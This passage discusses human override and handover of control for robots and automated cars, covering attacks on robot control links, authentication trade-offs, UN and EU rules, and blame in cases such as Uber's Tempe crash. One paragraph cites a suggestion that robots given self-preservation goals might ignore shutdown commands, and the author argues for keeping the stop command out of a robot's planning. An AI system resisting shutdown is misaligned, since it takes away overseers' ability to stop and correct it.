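Finally, the override has to work under load. It should disconnect the faulty function but leave the person any power assistance needed to undo the damage. Suppose software wrongly drives a robot arm down onto a patient. A switch that cuts all motor power stops the arm, but a nurse may then have to lift a 30 kg arm against locked brakes. A better switch would disconnect the automatic commands and let the nurse use the motors to raise the arm slowly. Designers should test the override with the arm fully extended and pressing down, since one that works on an idle arm may fail under load.

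### Hostile input

An attacker can supply false data. This makes the probabilities above unreliable, because sensors that rarely fail together by chance may do so under attack. *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines* (Atkinson, 2015) argues that autonomy gives attackers new methods, such as influencing what a machine pays attention to or creating a conflict between its goals. Attackers may not need to take command if they can get the machine's own software to produce the wrong action.

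*To Make a Robot Secure*, published in 2015 by Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington, showed that both approaches were realistic. The researchers experimented on the Raven II, a research robot that a surgeon operates from a distance. They interfered with communication between operator and robot while people did a simple task with it. They could make the robot harder to control and also take control of it.

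They also found that an attacker could turn the robot's automatic stop, which was meant to prevent dangerous movements, against its operator. Triggering it repeatedly could keep the robot from working, which security engineers call denial of service. If the robot takes 30 seconds to restart, it loses half its working time to one false stop a minute. In a warehouse this is expensive, but during surgery it could injure the patient. The experiments used a research robot and no patients, so they show a weakness in the design but not how likely an attack on a hospital is.

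The robot should keep its automatic stop, because the dangerous movements it prevents can also happen without an attacker. The system should authenticate the commands that can trigger a stop, record the cause of each stop, and alert the operator when stops become unusually frequent. The surgical team also needs a way to withdraw the instruments by hand.

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a security weakness in several of Unitree's commercial robots, including the G1 humanoid that Siemens used in its work cell. It could let someone within wireless range take complete control of a robot, and the compromised robot could then attack other robots nearby. In the Siemens cell, the emergency stop message had to pass through software on the robot before the balancing software could act on it. If an attacker controls the computer that receives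 a stop message, people can't rely on that message to stop the robot.

A robot might also fail to stop because of its own goals. Atkinson suggests that designers of robots for rescue or war may give them self-preservation as a default goal, which could lead a robot to ignore a shutdown command in some situations, though he reports no experiment. He also warns that badly informed attempts to constrain an autonomous machine from outside sacrifice its main strength, the ability to act in ways its designers could not anticipate. That is a reasonable objection to a long list of forbidden actions, but a stop command limits this ability very little. A designer can keep the stop command out of the robot's planning, so that the software never weighs a shutdown against other goals.

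### Checking who is asking for control

A robot that hands control to anyone who asks is easy to steal or misuse. Before handing over, it should check that the request comes from a particular person or console, that this person has the authority to drive, and that the request is new rather than a copy of an old one. Murphy and Woods's law on roles implies such a check, since a robot cannot respond to people according to their roles without knowing who they are.

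The check takes time, however, and it can fail. Suppose a drone has a time budget of 10 seconds, its pilot needs 4 seconds to take over, and logging in takes 8. The pilot would be 2 seconds too late even with the right password. Operators should therefore log in at the start of a shift, and the robot should keep confirming the connection in the background. At the handover, the software then only has to check that the request comes from an approved session, which takes a fraction of a second.

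A stricter check keeps out more attackers but also locks out more legitimate operators. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 emergency takeovers and two hostile attempts a year. A strict check that rejects 1 per cent of operators and admits 1 per cent of attackers would result in 10 lockouts and 0.02 break-ins a year. A looser check that rejects 0.1 per cent of operators and admits 20 per cent of attackers would result in 1 lockout and 0.4 break-ins. The strict check is better only if one break-in is worse than about 24 lockouts, which could be true for a driverless lorry but is probably false for a robot that carries laundry.

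These figures understate the risk of the looser check, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten will succeed. Blocking an account after several failures would prevent this, but it would also let an attacker lock out the operator by failing on purpose. A robot can avoid that by refusing further attempts from the suspicious connection while leaving the operator's existing session open.

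Designers can reduce the conflict by asking for less proof when a command can do less harm. Anyone standing beside a ground robot should be able to stop it with a button, though only an authorised person should be able to restart it. Someone without a login, such as a firefighter whose way it is blocking, might also need to move it a short distance. A physical control behind a cover could let them do this at walking pace, while the robot sounds an alarm and records who used it. A thief could misuse the control too, but only in person, and would not get far unnoticed.

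A remote operator has no cover to open, so a company needs another way for the operator to connect to the robot when the login service fails. It could keep a spare console with its own credentials and a separate radio link, and require a supervisor to approve its use. Staff should practise using the console with the main login service switched off, because an operator who first looks for it during an emergency may run out of time.

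## Legal duties and blame when a handover fails

When an operator can't find the spare console in time, the fault may lie with the operator, with the company that never ran a drill, or with both. Legal rules settle part of this in advance by setting out what the machine must do, how long the person has to take over, and who is responsible for the machine's movements at each moment. The most detailed rules cover self-driving cars on motorways.

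### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. According to the United Nations, it entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), allows up to 130 km/h, but a car going faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

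The Regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If an event is known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. If the event is unexpected, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must issue the demand when it detects the event. The demand then follows a fixed sequence.

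| Time since the demand began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, and suspend films or games on its own screens |
| 4 s at the latest | Add a vibration, unless stationary, and make the warning more urgent |
| 10 s at the earliest | Start a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop with hazard lights on |
| After stopping | Switch the automation off and stay put until the driver acts |

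At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the hardest it should normally brake in this manoeuvre, takes another 163 m. The demand for the driver to take over at a motorway exit must therefore come at least 524 m before the exit. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 200 m.

Unexpected obstacles may be much closer than that, so the Regulation requires the car to handle them. The car must keep driving throughout the demand to take over, stop if its lane is blocked and brake harder in an emergency. If a driver needs 12 seconds to respond, the car should slow down rather than crash. In the earlier calculation, about 1 per cent of older drivers who were reading had made no input after ten seconds. Under this rule, the car would stop unnecessarily for them, which is still a hazard on a motorway, especially if the car can't reach the hard shoulder. After a severe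 failure, the car may start stopping at once, without giving the driver ten seconds to respond.

The car must also check that a driver is available to take control. It needs at least two signs of this from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Without them, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. A driver who faints could therefore be unconscious for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop.

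During a takeover demand, the car can hand over control when the driver takes hold of the wheel and is looking at the road or mirrors. The driver can also take over by steering firmly enough, but the force and duration required must rule out accidental input. In George and colleagues' simulator, the threshold was low enough for a driver's knee to trigger it by accident. The car may weaken or block an input that would cause an imminent collision. Once the driver has control, the car must not automatically switch to another mode that keeps steering or controlling speed, because the driver could then misjudge who was driving.

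### When responsibility returns to the driver

Regulation 157 governs how a car behaves, while national law determines who is prosecuted and who pays. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) describes an active lane-keeping system as being in primary control and driving in place of the driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" and gives them immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible to the regulator for the driving instead. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

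The immunity continues during a transition demand until the user takes control or the transition period expires, whichever comes first. Suppose a car has a ten-second transition period. If it breaks the speed limit eight seconds after the demand begins, the user has committed no offence. If the user has ignored the demand and the car is blocking a lane at 15 seconds, the user can be held responsible as a driver without having touched the wheel. The company can't rely on this shift in responsibility, because to obtain authorisation under the Act it has to show that the car can deal safely with a user who fails to respond.

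Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for accidents that an insured car causes while driving itself, so an injured person needn't wait for a court to work out who was driving. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government plans to have the full scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 in force in the second half of 2027.

A driver who grabs the wheel at nine seconds becomes responsible at once, yet Liang and colleagues found that drivers did best with 5 to 6 seconds left after their first input. If the obstacle is two seconds away, the driver is legally responsible despite having had almost no chance to drive. A court would need to know exactly when control passed. Regulation 157 requires a data recorder for this purpose, and the automation may not switch on unless the recorder is working.

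### The UN rules of 2026

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for automated driving in general, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global ones. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum voted twice on identical rules because countries belong to two different agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such provision.

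Draft Regulation 185 was not yet binding when news headlines described it as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 members object within six months, by the end of January 2027, so 13 objections would be needed to stop it.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an account by a vehicle-security company, describes two kinds of automated driving feature: those that need a "fallback user" to take over on request, and those that never do. The car must check that a fallback user is ready before transferring control. If that person is missing or doesn't respond, the car has to bring itself to a safe, controlled state. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal by the engineering body SAE, would have both kinds aim to stop in a safe location. SAE wanted the official guidance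 to be clear that having a person in the car doesn't justify a worse stop.

The new rules also differ from Regulation 157 in how a manufacturer shows that its vehicle is safe. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), they rely more on safety management, a documented safety argument and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes sense for rules that cover vehicles as different as a private car and a driverless shuttle. But a safety argument is harder for outsiders to check than a ten-second rule, which they can test with a stopwatch, because they need access to the argument and the expertise to find its gaps.

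### Stopping and supervising other robots

Robots in general have no equivalent of the ten-second rule. Instead, the European Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets broad duties on stopping and supervision. Most machines need an emergency stop, and releasing the stop button must only permit a restart, not cause one. The Regulation makes an exception where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, which may matter for a humanoid that falls over without power.

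The Machinery Regulation also requires that the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine receive a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and an alert when a dangerous situation is present or approaching. The supervisor may remotely stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run while the supervisory function is inactive. The machine must also carry out its own safety functions when the supervisor gives it an order. A warehouse robot should therefore not drive into a worker even if a supervisor orders it to. These rules don't set a response time for the supervisor or limit how many machines one person may supervise.

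ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The standard requires a protective stop, which safety devices can trigger, and a separate emergency stop for people to use. When a technician takes local control with a handheld unit, nobody may start the robot from another console. This prevents two people from giving commands at once, as the pilots of Air France 447 did. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use such standards to show that they have met their legal duties.

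Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and halt it in a safe state. The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). A robot maker first has to check whether Article 14 covers its machine, which depends on the robot's use and on how the Act treats that type of product.

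### From a vague wish to a test

A duty to allow "effective" oversight is hard to test. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) sorted 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research into six categories and 21 subcategories. They then applied the scheme to another 448 requirements, of which only one concerned recovery from failure, three concerned starting or restarting the system, and four concerned overriding it or shutting it down. They concluded that designers under-specify what happens at failure, restart and handover.

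The gap is probably real but smaller than those counts suggest. In the first collection, 11 requirements concerned recovery and another 11 concerned override. Some handover duties also come under other headings, such as who is responsible for what. But many existing requirements are too vague to test. One requires a system to "provide enough information about the developing event so that the operator can intervene effectively". Two engineers could watch the same trial and disagree about "enough" and "effectively".

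Mavridou and colleagues argue that a requirement covering failures should specify who stabilises the machine, who diagnoses the problem and who decides what happens next. For example, a hospital might want its delivery robots to "hand over smoothly when they get stuck". The table shows how the hospital could make this requirement measurable, using invented figures.

| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
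| When does the robot ask? | Within 2 seconds of finding no route |
| Who keeps it stable? | The robot, which stands still until an operator accepts control |
| What does the operator receive? | The camera picture, the cause, and what the robot will do if nobody answers |
| What counts as success? | The operator accepts within 30 seconds and drives 5 m past the blockage without touching anything |
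| How often must this work? | In at least 95 per cent of unannounced requests |
| What if nobody accepts? | The robot stays clear of doorways and waits for an authorised person to release it |

The hospital then needs 59 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot and its operators meet the 95 per cent target. If their true success rate were only 95 per cent, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 59. If one trial failed, the hospital would need 93 in total. Twenty successes in a row would be weak evidence, because a system that works only 90 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance of achieving them. To demonstrate a 99 per cent success rate with the same confidence, the hospital would need 299 trials without a failure.

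These numbers hold only if the trials are independent, and 59 attempts by one skilled operator would mostly show how well that operator performs. The hospital should spread the attempts over different people and shifts, and count anyone who never answers as a failure. It should test the case in the last row separately, with the console unattended. That test takes no operator's time, so the hospital can repeat it far more often.

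### The moral crumple zone

When a handover fails, people tend to first blame whoever was nearest the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over the technology absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, whether or not anyone intended this.

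One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in one of the plant's main tanks, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

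Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission recommended better design of controls and displays, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had tolerated a recurring blockage in the pipes and cut corners on valve tests.

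The concept describes a pattern in how people assign blame, but it doesn't by itself show that blaming a particular operator is unfair. That depends on what the operator could have done. Two later cases involving cars lead to different conclusions.

### The Uber safety driver

When Elish wrote, Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, didn't yet know whether she would face charges. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

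This fits Elish's pattern closely, since only the operator in the driving seat faced criminal charges. She hadn't chosen the one-second delay before emergency braking, or the change from two operators in each car to one. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had cameras that could have revealed inattentive operators, but its managers rarely checked the recordings.

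Vasquez did have some control, however. Her job was to watch the road, but she was looking at a phone. Tempe police concluded that she could have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention. Her conviction was less unfair than the absence of any comparable penalty for Uber, whose decisions made her the last safeguard and left her alone with a monotonous task. Uber did reach a financial settlement with members of Herzberg's family.

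### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

Autopilot is a level 2 system. UN Regulation 171, which covers such systems in countries that apply it, treats them as able to perform only part of the driving. The driver never hands over the whole task, so Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

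In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, so a higher court could still change the result.

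This is evidence against a strong version of Elish's idea, in which the nearest person always shields the company from blame. The jury blamed the driver more than Tesla, yet ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because a prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil jury can divide fault between several parties. Civil courts may therefore be better at holding the company behind a failed handover liable. But the shares of fault must add up to 100 per cent, so each point a company shifts onto the operator reduces its share of the compensation.

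### What an operator owes

There is a good argument for holding operators responsible. Someone who accepts the job of watching a machine has promised to pay attention for the sake of people who never agreed to the risk, such as pedestrians. Other safeguards may depend on that promise. A lifeguard who watches films on duty is at fault even if the beach is usually quiet and the tower is badly placed. If operators could always blame the design, they would have less reason to stay off their phones.

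But operators can't promise more attention than people are able to give. Bainbridge warned that even motivated people struggle to stay attentive beyond about half an hour when little happens, so a lapse late in a dull shift differs from a decision to look at a phone. The duty to pay attention also can't cover events that attention would not have changed. An operator may be watching carefully and still fail if the warning comes 0.2 seconds before impact or the camera picture hides the obstacle.

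A fair way to judge an operator is to ask whether an attentive, trained person with the same display, controls and time would probably have prevented the harm. It appears that such a person would have done so in Tempe, and an attentive driver in Key Largo would have stopped at the junction. This is much less clear at Three Mile Island, because the instruments misled people who were trying to understand them. The company's responsibility depends separately on whether it could have foreseen the lapse and taken reasonable steps to guard against it, so both the company and the operator can be at fault.

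A company can learn much of this from trials before anyone is hurt. If alert operators who know the robot well can't pass the hospital's 59 trials, the company has little basis for blaming the operator on duty when a real handover fails.
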